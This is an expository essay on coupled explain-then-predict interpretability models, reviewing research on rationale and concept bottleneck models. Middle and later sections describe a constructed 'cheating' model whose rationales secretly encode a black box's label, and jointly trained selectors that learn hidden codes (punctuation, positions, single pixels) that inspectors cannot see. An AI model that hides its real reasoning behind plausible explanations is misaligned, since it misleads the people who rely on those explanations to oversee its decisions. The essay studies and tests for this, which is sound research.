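# Relocated opacity: when a model's answer follows from its explanation but the explanation itself is unexplained

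## Models that must answer from their own explanation

A neural network that sorts reviews or grades x-rays computes its answer through millions of numerical operations, and nobody can tell from those operations why it gave that answer. Some researchers respond by splitting the system into two stages, a design called a coupled architecture. The first stage, the explainer, produces an explanation, which may be a few words copied from the input, a list of named features with their values, or a piece of written reasoning. The second stage, the predictor, computes the answer from that explanation alone.

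The coupling ensures that the answer came from the explanation, but it does not show why the explainer, usually a large neural network itself, produced that explanation. Relocated opacity means that people can inspect the step from explanation to answer but not the step from input to explanation. How much such a model helps a doctor or judge who has to answer for its decisions depends on exactly what the coupling guarantees.

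### Three explainers for one review

A model might have to label this film review positive or negative: "The plot makes no sense and it runs far too long, but the two leads are wonderful and I would happily see it again." An ordinary classifier would take the whole text as input and return "positive".

One kind of explainer, a selector, passes on only selected parts of the input, which make up the rationale. Here the rationale might be "I would happily see it again", and the predictor has to label the review from those six words. Later selector models build on *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016), which used beer reviews from a website where reviewers also gave star ratings for qualities such as look and smell. For a five-star look, a good rationale would be the phrase "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". Nobody told the model which phrases to pick. Training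 pushed the selector toward words that were enough to predict the rating, and penalized it for picking many words or scattered ones. Its selections were then checked on about 1,000 reviews in which people had marked the topic of each sentence. Of the words the model selected for appearance, 96% came from sentences about appearance, against 81% for a neural baseline and 38% for a simpler word-based classifier. This is good evidence that the selector picked words from the right parts of the review, but it doesn't show what in the review made the selector pick them.

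A concept extractor outputs values for named concepts. For the film review, it might return "plot: poor; length: excessive; acting: excellent; would see again: yes", and the predictor would get only those four values, not the review itself. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to knee x-rays. Its extractor rated ten clinical features, such as bone spurs and the narrowing of the joint space, and its predictor graded the severity of the arthritis from those ratings. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image can intervene by changing that one value, and the predictor then recomputes the grade.

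The explainer can also be a text generator. It might write "The reviewer finds fault with the story but loved the actors and would watch it again", and a separate model would label the review from that sentence alone. In *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) built such a pair of networks for a reasoning task in which a model must say whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "A man in an orange vest leans over a pickup truck" implies "A man is touching a truck", and the human explanation in their dataset is that leaning over a truck implies touching it. The second network found the right label 96.8% of the time when it worked only from human explanations. With explanations from the first network, the figure fell to 81.7%, a little below the 84.0% of a model that labeled the sentences directly. However, the human writers had the advantage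 of knowing the correct label when they wrote.

Berthon and van der Schaar's *Language Bottleneck Models for Qualitative Knowledge State Modeling* (2025) uses the same arrangement with large language models. One model turns a student's past answers into a short written summary of what the student knows and gets wrong. A second model receives the summary and a new question, and predicts whether the student will answer it correctly. When the researchers simulated students and gave GPT-4o, as the second model, a true description of each one's knowledge, it predicted the answers with 98% accuracy. They conclude that the difficult part is writing a good summary, which is the first model's task.

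### What the coupling guarantees

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, write the selector model as a formula:

m(x) = m_p(m_s(x) ⊙ x)

Here x is the input, a sequence of n words in numerical form. The selector m_s takes all of x and returns a mask, a row of n zeros and ones with one digit per word. The sign ⊙ means multiplication position by position, which keeps every word that has a one and blanks out every word that has a zero. The predictor m_p computes the answer, m(x), from only the remaining words. The film review has 24 words, so a mask of eighteen zeros followed by six ones leaves "I would happily see it again". The input x appears twice in the formula because the selector works on the whole review.

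The other two explainers fit a more general form, input → explanation → answer. If x is the input, g the explainer and f the predictor, the answer is f(g(x)). Koh and colleagues write their model this way. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, uses the same composition to distinguish concept bottlenecks in language models from methods that analyze an already trained model.

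If two inputs x and x′ lead to the same explanation, so that g(x) = g(x′), the predictor returns the same answer for both (or the same probabilities, if it involves chance). For example, if someone changes "wonderful" to "dreadful" in the review but the selector still passes on the same six words in the same places, the label cannot change. Input that the selector leaves out can therefore affect the predictor only by changing the explanation. The explanation is faithful by construction because it is provably the only thing the predictor uses.

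Much of the later dispute is about that exception. The selector had access to "The plot makes no sense", and those words may well have affected which six words it passed on.

Withholding input from the predictor can also lower accuracy when the explanation does not contain enough information. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith, 2020) gives the example of a question about what people are trying to do when they eat a hamburger with friends. The choices are "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion", and the explanation is that a hamburger with friends usually indicates a good time. The predictor received the choices and the explanation but not the question. Even with explanations written by people, it reached 84.8% accuracy, compared with 90.4% for a model that also received the question. On a later version of the dataset, the figures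 were 68.6% and 80.8%. Because the predictor saw the answer choices directly, the guarantee that input affects the answer only through the explanation applied to the question but not to the choices.

In many models that print an explanation before their answer, the answer is not guaranteed to depend only on the explanation. The best-known case is chain-of-thought, in which a language model writes out reasoning steps and then answers. *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (2024), a review of the field, distinguishes it from explain-then-predict models because its answer depends on both the input and the explanation. Steerling-8B, a language model with a vocabulary of more than 33,000 named concepts, is a less obvious case. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, designed it so that the score of every possible next word is an exact sum of three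 contributions: one from the named concepts, one from a much larger set of unnamed ones, and a remainder. A user can measure how much of an output came through the named concepts, but the unnamed concepts and the remainder can also affect it.

### Explanations that come after the answer

The more common practice reverses the order. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes predict-then-explain models, which first compute an answer from the input and then generate an explanation from both. Camburu and colleagues also built one, in which a classifier chose the label and a text generator then wrote a justification from it. Deleting the generator would not change any label. When the researchers graded a sample by hand, 35% of the model's explanations for correct labels were right. Their coupled model scored 50% with a similar design and 64% with an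 improved text generator. The scores are not fully comparable because the researchers had tuned the predict-then-explain model for its labels and the coupled ones for their explanations.

Other methods look for an explanation inside a network that has already been trained. A probe, for example, is a small classifier that tries to recover a concept from the network's internal state. Madsen and colleagues point out that a successful probe proves the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Sometimes the concept is also hard to recover. Koh and colleagues probed an ordinary x-ray model for their ten clinical features and got an average error of 0.68, compared with about 0.53 for the models they had trained to produce those features.

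An after-the-fact explanation can be very convincing, so *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its answer, and plausible if it convinces people. In the paper's example, a judge receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there, because the judge has no reason to doubt it.

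If people work better with the explanations, that doesn't show the explanations are accurate either. The two researchers imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the system works.

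### How the two stages learn

Two coupled models with the same formula can differ a good deal according to how their builders trained them. Koh and colleagues distinguish three regimes, for data in which each input x comes with true concept values c and a true answer y:

- In independent training, the explainer learns to produce c from x, and the predictor separately learns to produce y from the true c. The two meet only when the model goes into use.
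- In sequential training, the explainer learns first, and the predictor then learns from the explainer's actual output, mistakes included.
- In joint training, both learn at once by minimizing a single sum: the error in the answer, plus λ times the error in the concepts. A small λ puts most of the weight on the answer.

The most important difference is whether errors in the answer feed back into the explainer. Under joint training they do, so the explainer changes in whatever way helps its predictor. This can improve accuracy. On photographs of 200 bird species, independent and sequential training gave error rates of about 24%, joint training 20%, and an ordinary network without concepts 17.5%. On the x-rays, all three coupled versions did at least about as well as the ordinary network, so there was no lost accuracy to recover. The risk of joint training is that a value labeled "wing color"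 comes to encode other information as well. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces this problem to the training objective itself. Independent training keeps the concepts closest to their human meaning, according to *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025), but the predictor then receives noisy values in use that were absent from its training.

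The beer-review model was trained jointly, and it is an extreme case because it had no human rationales to learn from. Only the error in the ratings and the penalties on length and scatter shaped its selector. The networks that labeled sentence pairs from written explanations were trained independently. The builders of the student-summary model can reward the summary writer for the accuracy of a second model that stays fixed, which can put the same pressure on the writer as joint training.

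For selectors, the main example of separate training is FRESH, which Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*. It has three parts:

1. A support model learns to predict the label from the full text. Its only further use is to give each word an importance score, for instance from its attention weights, which are the numbers that set how strongly one word affects the processing of another.
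2. An extractor turns the scores into a rationale. In the simplest version it keeps the highest-scoring words, or the highest-scoring unbroken passage, up to a fixed share of the text.
3. A new classifier learns the task from these rationales alone and never receives a full text.

Koh and colleagues call this sequential training. The classifier adapts to the extractor, but the extractor gets no training signal from the classifier. The importance scores need not be faithful to anything. Even if they misdescribe the support model, the final classifier still sees only the rationale. Label information still affects the selection, however, because the support model learned to predict the label from the whole text before it scored any words.

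FRESH lost little accuracy on some tasks and more on others. Given 30% of each film review, it scored 0.94, while a model given the full text scored 0.95. Given 20% of the words in single sentences, it scored 0.81, compared with 0.90 for the full text. Its scores also varied much less than those of joint training. On the single sentences, the joint method of Lei and colleagues scored between 0.47 and 0.84 depending on the random starting point, while FRESH scored between 0.80 and 0.82.

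Jain and colleagues also asked people to label film reviews from the rationales. People got 92% right from FRESH's unbroken passages and 99% from passages chosen by human annotators. They still got 84% right from passages picked at random, which they found almost as easy to read as FRESH's and labelled with nearly as much confidence. A predictor trained on random passages would be just as faithful by construction as FRESH, because the guarantee holds for any way of choosing the explanation, even one with no reasons behind it.

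### Three questions about one answer

Someone who receives an answer from a coupled model may want to know three different things, and the coupling settles only one of them.

When a model must answer from its own explanation, people can investigate why that explanation led to that answer. The predictor sees only the explanation, so anyone with access to the model can edit the explanation, run the predictor again and observe what changes. How much more they can learn depends on the predictor. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) uses a weighted sum with 25 to 35 nonzero weights per possible answer, so a person can see the whole step in a chart. The final classifier in FRESH is a large language network, and Jain and colleagues concede that they do not clearly understand how it uses the rationale. People can still test how it behaves on any given rationale.

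The formula does not explain why the model gave this explanation for this input. Jain and colleagues list as a limitation that their method cannot readily explain why a particular rationale was chosen. In *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021) argue that people understand a model only if they also understand how it gets from the input to the explanation, and they reject the claim that selector models are interpretable by design. In the film review example, the reader learns that the label rested on "I would happily see it again", but not why the explanation left out the complaint about the plot.

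*Is the explanation true?* A concept extractor can report a bone spur that is not there, and the predictor will then grade the arthritis accordingly. A selector can't invent words, but it can quote them out of context, as when it takes "good" from "nobody could call this good". Checking for truth requires some independent knowledge of the facts. Koh and colleagues compared their model's concept values with radiologists' ratings of x-rays held out of training. Berthon and van der Schaar simulated students with known misconceptions, so they could count how many misconceptions a summary wrongly attributed to a student. A teacher would not have this information about a real class.

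## The argument that the opacity has only moved

Zheng and colleagues base their case against selector models mainly on what a selector is able to do. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The selector processes the whole input, including everything it withholds from the predictor.
2. It can be as powerful as any classifier.
3. It can therefore settle the answer while it chooses the rationale, and choose one that leads the predictor to that answer.
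4. People who do not understand the selector cannot tell whether it did so.
5. Taking the rationale and the answer at face value is then no better than taking the answer of a black box (a model whose workings nobody can follow) at face value.

The first premise is hard to avoid because a word's relevance depends on the words around it. A selector without access to the rest of the sentence would treat the "good" in "nobody could call this good" like any other "good".

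The second depends on the builders. If they used a rule that anyone can read, such as "pass on the last sentence", the argument would not apply, because everyone would know why the model selected what it did. In practice they use neural networks. Jain and colleagues used the same kind of network, a pretrained language model called BERT, to score the words and to classify the rationales.

The third premise is true only if the choice of words can carry a hidden message. Conveying a positive or negative label takes only one yes-or-no signal. The 24-word film review contains 19 unbroken six-word passages, and there are 2,024 ways to pick three separate words from it. A selection can therefore indicate a label in addition to what the selected words mean.

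Some researchers deliberately give the selector an answer. Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, thought that selectors performed poorly partly because they had no direct access to the outcome they were supposed to justify. Their "introspective" selector predicts the outcome and uses that prediction to choose the words.

Joint training also makes it easier for a selector to control what its predictor learns. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021) illustrates this with an input of two sentences, the first more informative than the second. If the selector passes on the first sentence and the predictor has learned to use it, each network has a loss of 1. If both have settled on the second sentence, each has a loss of 2. But if the selector switches to the first sentence when the predictor has learned to use only the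 second, the loss rises to 10. A selector that happens to start with the worse sentence therefore tends to stay with it. The selector would then be choosing its rationale because of where training happened to start, and no reader could discover that from the rationale.

Jacovi and Goldberg had made much the same argument in 2020. They warned that a model advertised as "select, then predict" may predict first, then select, then predict again. People tend to read a highlighted passage either as a summary made before the decision or as evidence for a decision already made. The first reading is wrong if the model made a hidden prediction before selecting the passage, and the second contradicts the advertised order of steps. A selector could work as a true summarizer if it had no access to the task, but they knew of no such model.

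### A model that counts words

Zheng and colleagues then construct a model that meets the definition of a coupled architecture but whose rationales are useless as explanations. Their poster on the work labels it "a cheating rationale model". It has three parts:

- A hidden classifier, c′, labels the full review positive or negative. It is an ordinary black box.
- A selector, s′, passes on the first word of the review if the label is positive, and the first two words if it is negative.
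- A predictor, c, learns to reproduce the labels of c′ from those one or two words.

The predictor only has to count the words that the selector passes on. If c′ labels the film review positive, the selector passes on "The", and the predictor returns "positive". If c′ labels it negative, the selector passes on "The plot", and the predictor returns "negative".

For any review of two or more words, the predictor can return the label that c′ computed. The coupled model is then as accurate as a classifier that reads the full text, because its answers come from such a classifier. Coupled models often lose accuracy when the rationale leaves out something useful, but this one does not. Builders who compared designs by accuracy alone might well prefer it.

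Its rationale is also faithful by construction, since the predictor used only the word "The". An overseer can confirm this by adding the word "plot" to the rationale, which changes the answer to negative, and then removing it, which changes the answer back. This information about the predictor is accurate, but it doesn't explain why the praise for the actors outweighed the complaints about the plot, because that weighing took place in c′.

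Few people would accept "The" as a reason for calling a film good. A tester could also expose the trick without examining the selector, by giving the predictor only the word "dreadful" and getting "positive" back.

### The same trick with sensible words

The next version removes both giveaways. The hidden classifier still labels the full review, but the selector now passes on three words. It picks the three closest to a prepared list of positive words if the label is positive, or to a list of negative words if the label is negative. Closeness here is the distance between the words' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place words with similar uses near each other.

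On the film review, a positive label might lead the model to select "wonderful", "happily" and "again", and a negative label might lead it to select "no", "too" and "long". Either set would seem to justify its label. The predictor would also pass the tester's check, because it can now learn to treat "dreadful" as a negative word. The only fault is in the part of the model that selects the words, which nobody can read.

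The rationale in this version depends only on the text and the label that c′ gave it. Anyone with both, along with the word lists, could work out the same three words without knowing anything else about c′. So the conclusion of Zheng and colleagues is exactly right for this model. Someone who receives the rationale learns which encouraging or discouraging words the review contains, but nothing about c′ beyond its label.

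One countermeasure is to require fuller rationales. Yu and colleagues made the selector introspective and also trained it against an adversary, another network that predicts the label from the words left out. The selector then has to include any words that would help predict the label. Zheng and colleagues reply that a selector could pass on a full and sensible rationale that still contains the old signal of one or two opening words, and the predictor could use only that signal. The extra words would make the model look more reasonable than before.

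Anyone who inspected the program would still find c′ as a separate component. The last step of the construction therefore uses distillation to merge c′ and s′ into a single network, which learns to imitate the selections they produced together. The resulting model has one selector and one predictor, like any other model of this kind, and is just as opaque as before.

Zheng and colleagues add that a flexible selector could learn this behavior in ordinary training, without anyone intending it. The construction proves that such models can exist, but not that training tends to produce them. The paper's experiments test how selections react to small changes of wording and whether people can predict the reaction, so finding out how often trained selectors pass on hidden signals would require other experiments.

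FRESH, the method of Jain and colleagues, is a serious design that comes close to the construction, since it too starts from a classifier with access to the full text. But FRESH keeps a fixed share of each text, so the length of the rationale cannot signal the label. It also picks words by scores taken from the first classifier, whereas the disguised model compares words with a list that has no connection to c′. The words FRESH selects may therefore reveal something about what influenced the first classifier, although nothing guarantees it.

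### Rationales compared with image features

Zheng and colleagues also compare the rationale with the embedding in an ordinary image classifier. Most of the network turns the picture into an embedding, which is a list of numbers, and the last layer computes the label from a weighted sum of those numbers. This is also a two-stage model, and its last stage is simpler than the predictor in most rationale models. People can even recognize some order in the embedding, because pictures of similar things tend to get similar numbers. Researchers still rarely offer the embedding alone as the explanation for a label because, according to Zheng and colleagues, the part that produces it is a black box. They conclude that a rationale should not count as an explanation by default either, even though it consists of words.

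The comparison is a good answer to anyone who claims a model is interpretable just because it produces an explanation and then computes its answer from that explanation. A builder could cut almost any layered network in two and call the numbers at the cut its explanation. Those numbers would be faithful by construction, because the later layers use nothing else. If that were enough for interpretability, nearly every neural network would be interpretable.

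The comparison with an embedding is weaker against rationales in particular, because an embedding has the more basic defect that people can't read it. People could label most film reviews correctly from FRESH's passages, but they couldn't do anything similar with a list of numbers from an image classifier.

A rationale also consists of pieces of the input, so a reader can find "I would happily see it again" in the review, check the surrounding sentences and object that the selector left out the complaint about the plot. By contrast, each number in an embedding may depend on every pixel in the picture, so a reader usually can't point to a part of the picture that the embedding leaves out.

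These differences suggest that Zheng and colleagues give only part of the reason embeddings don't count as explanations. If people could read the numbers in an embedding, many would probably accept them as at least a partial explanation. The x-ray ratings of Koh and colleagues are also numbers inside a network, but radiologists can read and correct them.

However, being readable also makes a rationale more likely to mislead. Someone who reads "wonderful" in a rationale naturally assumes that the word's meaning led to the answer, which would be false in a model that counts words. Few people look at an embedding and think they know how the last layer used it.

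### What the coupling still rules out

Zheng and colleagues state their conclusion more strongly in their introduction than in their abstract. In the introduction they write that if both networks are flexible enough, the two-stage structure provides "no intrinsic interpretability". In the abstract they suggest only that rationale models are perhaps less interpretable than people expected.

The constructed model is only one example, but it is enough to show that the coupling alone does not ensure that anyone can find out why the model gave one answer rather than another. It cannot show that every coupled model is as opaque as a black box, since a selector that picks sentences for their relevance would fit the same formula.

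The premise that people cannot tell what an opaque selector did is also too strong if it means that they can have no evidence about it. They may know how the explainer learned. In the independently trained x-ray model, for example, nothing rewarded the extractor for settling the arthritis grade in advance. People can know this without understanding the network, and it is a reason to worry less, though it does not prove that the extractor's ratings are free of hidden information.

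Defenders of selector models can also point out that, unlike a black box, these models guarantee that unselected input contributes nothing to the prediction. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* calls this "certification of exclusion". Attention weights don't guarantee this, because a word with a low weight can still have a large effect on the answer. Selection replaces the low weight with zero. Even the model that counts words has this property, so the claim that the structure provides no interpretability is, taken literally, false.

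How much the exclusion is worth depends on what someone wants to exclude. Suppose that a coupled model screens job applications and rejects one with the rationale "two years of experience". The applicant's name is not in the rationale. There are two ways to test whether it mattered:

- Change the name but keep the same words selected. The predictor receives the same rationale as before, so the answer stays the same. In the notation of Jacovi and Goldberg, this test holds the mask h fixed and computes m_p(h ⊙ x).
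- Change the name and run the whole model again, which means computing m_p(m_s(x) ⊙ x). The selector may now pass on "led a team of twelve", and the predictor may accept the application.

The guarantee covers the first test but not the second, which is the one that matters to an applicant who suspects discrimination. Jain and colleagues motivate their work partly with the worry that a model may use sensitive features such as gender. If the rationale doesn't mention gender or anything that reveals it, the predictor cannot use it, but the selector still can. To rule that out, the builders would have to remove gender and anything that reveals it before the selector receives the application. The removal, rather than the coupling, would then prevent the whole model from using gender.

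The claim that unselected input contributes nothing to the prediction is therefore true of the predictor but can be false of the model as a whole. In the word-counting example, only the first word of a positive review is selected, but the unselected words may have determined the answer. *Unsupervised Selective Rationalization with Noise Injection* (Storek, Subbiah and McKeown, 2023) describes another limit of this guarantee, which is that it does not ensure that the rationale contains a plausible explanation.

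The exclusion objection defeats the strong conclusion but not the weak one. The premises also support a more definite claim than "less than expected". A coupled model always provides information about its predictor, but the coupling does not settle whether the model also provides any information about why the selector favored one side of a mixed review. That depends on further facts about the selector.

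### Explanations that are themselves unexplained

Zheng and colleagues hold that people must understand how a model gets from the input to the explanation. A more general objection from the philosophy of explanation is that every explanation rests on something unexplained, yet many are still good.

In *What Good Is an Explanation?*, the philosopher Peter Lipton calls this the why regress. Most children discover that they can answer any explanation with another "why?". Lipton's example is that the same side of the moon always faces the earth because the moon takes as long to spin once on its axis as to orbit the earth. That may be a good explanation even for someone who has no idea why the two periods are equal. Lipton concludes that the regress is harmless, and that any theory that requires an explanation to be explained itself must be wrong.

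Lipton prefers a causal theory, on which explaining an event means giving information about its causes. People can know that one thing caused another without knowing what caused the first. By this standard, a rationale seems acceptable as an explanation. The predictor returned "positive" because it received "I would happily see it again", and this is true even if nobody knows why the selector passed on those words.

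A good reply is that the unexplained part of the coupled model belongs to the decision that someone wants explained. In the moon example, it is a separate matter, and Lipton calls the question about it "different but excellent". The selector runs after the review arrives and before the label appears, and a person who asks why the model called this review positive is asking about everything the model computed in between.

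This reply doesn't lead to an endless series of demands, because it requires only an account of what happened between input and answer. Why the builders chose their training data and how the selector came to have its particular weights are further questions, like the one about the moon's two periods.

Lipton cautiously proposes that a cause explains an event when it made the difference to whether the event happened, and when the description identifies what made that difference. This account also supports the reply. Suppose that decayed insulation caused a fire, and that page 17 of the accident report mentions the insulation. "The event mentioned on page 17" then refers to the cause but explains nothing, because the fire would have happened without the report. The explanation of the word-counting model has a similar problem. "It received the word 'The'" describes the cause of the positive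 label, but which word it received made no difference, because any other single word would have had the same effect.

The disguised model passes this test, since its predictor does respond to the meaning of the words. Another of Lipton's examples fits it better. If a region is full of foxes, the size of the fox population explains a rabbit's death better than the movements of the particular fox that killed it, because another fox would probably have killed it anyway. In the disguised model, the hidden classifier's label corresponds to the fox population. If the review had not contained "happily" but c′ had still labeled it positive, the selector would have found another encouraging word. Lipton admits that people often give the actual cause some credit in such cases, and suggests that it may explain how something happened rather than why. That seems about right for the three words, through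 which the answer reached the predictor.

Lipton also points out that people often ask why one thing happened rather than another, and that the right answer depends on the comparison. Syphilis can explain why Smith rather than Jones developed paresis, a form of partial paralysis, if Jones did not have syphilis, but it can't explain why Smith rather than Doe developed it if Doe had syphilis too. Suppose two film reviews both contain the sentence "I would happily see it again". The selector passes this sentence to the predictor from the first review and a complaint from the second, and the model labels the first review positive and the second negative. The sentence explains why the predictor favored "positive" over "negative" when it received those words. It can't explain why the model treated the two reviews differently, because both contain it. To explain that, people have to know why the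 selections differed.

The reply is therefore strongest where the input supports more than one answer, because the choice of rationale then determines the answer. Decisions about loans, parole and difficult diagnoses are often like this. The reply matters much less for a review that contains only praise, where almost any selection would lead to the same label. It also does not answer the regress objection for anyone who only wants to know how the predictor behaves.

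### Discovery and justification

A related defense treats the explainer as a source of suggestions. Philosophers of science distinguish the context of discovery, in which someone comes up with an idea, from the context of justification, in which people test and defend it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery*, the view that an idea's merit does not depend on how someone arrived at it became widely accepted in the 19th century. Karl Popper later held that how a new idea occurs to a person matters to psychology but is irrelevant to the logic of knowledge. If that is right, perhaps nobody needs to know how a selector produced its rationale, as long as people can judge the result.

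*Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede, 2022) defends the use of opaque neural networks in science. One of its cases comes from knot theory. Researchers suspected a connection between a knot's geometric properties and its signature, a number that comes from algebra. They trained a network to predict the signature from the geometric properties. Its accuracy was about 0.78, compared with 0.25 by chance, so there probably was a connection. The researchers then measured which properties mattered most to the network's predictions, found that three stood out, and used those to formulate a conjecture. The network's opacity did no harm because its predictions played no part in proving anything.

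Duede limits this defense to cases where people justify the final claim independently of the network. When the output is the basis for a high-stakes decision, as in medical diagnosis, the reasons for the decision lie in the network's internal logic, which is opaque, so no one can evaluate them.

Coupled models fall on both sides of this line. If an extractor reports a bone spur, a radiologist can check the finding against the x-ray without knowing how the extractor arrived at it. A rationale alone allows only part of such a check. A reader can confirm that the words are in the review and that they favor the label. To find out whether they represent the review fairly, the reader has to read the full review and weigh the praise against the complaints. That would justify the label, but the justification would come from the reader, and the model would have contributed only a suggestion. People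 use such models largely to avoid doing this for every case.

Some philosophers would say that this asks too much of machines. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, worry that people hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, and they review evidence that human decisions have serious transparency problems too. A judge who cites a defendant's record may be unable to say why the record seemed more important than the defendant's age. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, rejects this reasoning, and Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, describe two kinds of situation in which a higher standard for algorithms is justified. This dispute is about how much transparency people should demand. Zheng and colleagues compare coupled models with black boxes rather than with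 judges, so their argument would hold even if judges were just as opaque.

### Letting the classifier decide openly

Researchers who accept that a selector can determine the answer without this being visible still disagree about what to do. Zheng and colleagues want the explanation to come before the answer, from a selector that people understand. Jacovi and Goldberg prefer to have the answer come first. In their proposal, the predictor computes its answer from the full text. The selector then looks for words from which the same predictor returns the same answer, and a last step verifies that it does. Because the predictor has already answered when the selector runs, the selector cannot influence that answer.

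Zheng and colleagues object that this requires running the predictor on text with words blanked out. Such text can differ so much from the predictor's training text that its answers become arbitrary. Jacovi and Goldberg try to prevent this by also training the predictor on randomly blanked texts.

*Are Compact Rationales Free?* (2026) uses a similar order for microscope slides, which the software divides into small tiles. An existing classifier, which the researchers leave unchanged, labels the slide using all its tiles. A selector then looks for a fixed number of tiles that would be enough for the classifier to give that label a high probability, while the remaining tiles alone would give it a low one. The classifier is as opaque as before, but the method does not present the selected tiles as the source of the label. It also loses the exclusion guarantee, because any tile may have contributed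 to the label.

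## Explanations that carry the answer in code

Zheng and colleagues designed their word-counting model by hand to prove that a coupled model can signal its answer through a meaningless pattern. Other researchers have found that ordinary training can produce a similar, unintended code between a selector and its predictor. They have also proposed several ways to prevent this, but each leaves part of the problem unsolved.

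### Full stops for praise, commas for complaints

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* calls the problem degeneration. A degenerate rationale reveals the label through trivial information, such as punctuation or position, instead of through words that explain the label. For example, a selector might pass on a full stop from every positive review and a comma from every negative one, or the first word of the text for one label and the last word for the other. The predictor can then get every label right from the shortest possible rationale, which is what training usually rewards.

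In a real example from the beer dataset, a reviewer called a beer "really cloudy", compared it to swamp water and complained that it had "no head, no lacing". The method of Lei and colleagues selected "really cloudy lots", "yellow", "no" and "no". The introspective selector, which predicts the label before it chooses any words, selected only ". looks", "no" and "no". *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* warns that introspection on its own makes degeneration worse, because a selector that already has an accurate label only needs to encode it in the words it selects.

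Jacovi and Goldberg use a broader term, the Trojan explanation. This is an explanation that carries information in a way its readers would not expect. They describe three types:

- In a highlight signal, the positions of the selected words give away the label, whatever the words are. A selector might choose from the first half of a positive review and from the second half of a negative one.
- In an arbitrary token mapping, the selected words or characters stand for labels by a convention that makes no sense to people. Full stops and commas are one example, and the number of capital letters is another.
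- In a default class, the selector passes on evidence for every label except one, and the predictor returns that label whenever it receives no evidence for the others.

The default class is a borderline case, since a person who finds no complaint in a review may reasonably call it positive. It misleads only readers who assume the selected words were the reason for the label. Because the definition of a Trojan depends on what readers expect, nobody can list every Trojan and test for each one.

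### Why one feature is enough

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, proved that joint training can actively favor such codes. They consider methods that train both networks to maximize the average of

log p(y | selected features) − λR(s)

Here y is the true label and p is the probability that the predictor gives it. The mask s records which features the selector picked, R(s) is a penalty on the number of features, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Their Lemma 1 assumes that the input fully determines the label, that the number of possible labels K is no larger than the number of features D, and that every extra feature raises the penalty. Under those conditions, a pair of networks that reaches the maximum selects at most one feature per input.

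The proof works by counting. A selector that may pick at most one of D features has D + 1 possible selections, including the empty one. It can therefore work out the label from the full input and use a different selection for each label, and the predictor can learn which selection stands for which label. Every answer is then correct, so the first part of the score cannot rise, and a second feature would only add to the penalty. For example, a 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit allows 785 possible selections to represent ten digits, and the brightness of the selected pixel doesn't matter.

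The lemma describes the best possible solution, which real training may not find. It also assumes noise-free labels, but Jethani and colleagues extend the argument to uncertain ones. A selection can then stand for a probability, such as a 70% chance that the digit is a 7. A selector that may pick up to two of the 784 pixels has 307,721 possible selections, so it can encode very small differences in probability.

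Requiring longer rationales doesn't solve the problem, because longer rationales can be chosen in even more ways. The problem is still relevant because researchers continue to train selectors and predictors jointly. In *Learn from A Rationalist*, Dai and Goebel (2026) train small language and image models this way and also have them imitate a larger model's selections and answers. Their penalty pulls the rationale toward a fixed share of the input, such as 10% of a film review, so Lemma 1 does not apply directly. They present the design as faithful, but the same guarantee would cover a predictor that used only a pixel's position. If the larger model had learned a code, the smaller ones would probably learn it too, because they copy both of its stages.

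### A digit from a single pixel

Jethani and colleagues found such a code when they applied L2X to MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 images of handwritten digits. L2X is an earlier joint method in which the builder fixes the number of features, and they allowed it one pixel per image. Its predictor named the right digit 96.0% of the time, compared with 97.8% for a network that received the whole image. One pixel's brightness can't identify a digit that reliably, so the predictor must have relied on which pixel the selector had picked.

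To measure this, they built an independent evaluator called EVAL-X. It learns to recognize digits from images in which a random half of the pixels, chosen anew each time, are blank. The pattern of blanks has no connection to the digit, so the evaluator has to learn from the visible pixels. The researchers then give it the pixels that a selector has picked. If it does much worse than that selector's own predictor, the choice of pixels probably carried information that the pixels themselves did not. Training a new network on the selected pixels would not test this, because the new network could learn the code.

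EVAL-X got only 11.4% of the digits right from the pixels L2X selected, about the same as guessing. Two other jointly trained methods, INVASE and BASE-X, also did much worse under EVAL-X than with their own predictors. BASE-X signaled some 1s and 7s by selecting only a few pixels or none.

Jethani and colleagues used the same idea to build their own coupled model, REAL-X. Its predictor learns only from random selections of features, while its selector learns to find a few features from which that predictor gets the right answer. The predictor never adapts to the selector, so the two cannot develop a private code. Their control, BASE-X, used the same optimization method but trained the two networks jointly.

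| Method | Training of the predictor | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2X, one pixel | joint | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | joint | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | joint | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | separate | 93.8% | 86.7% |

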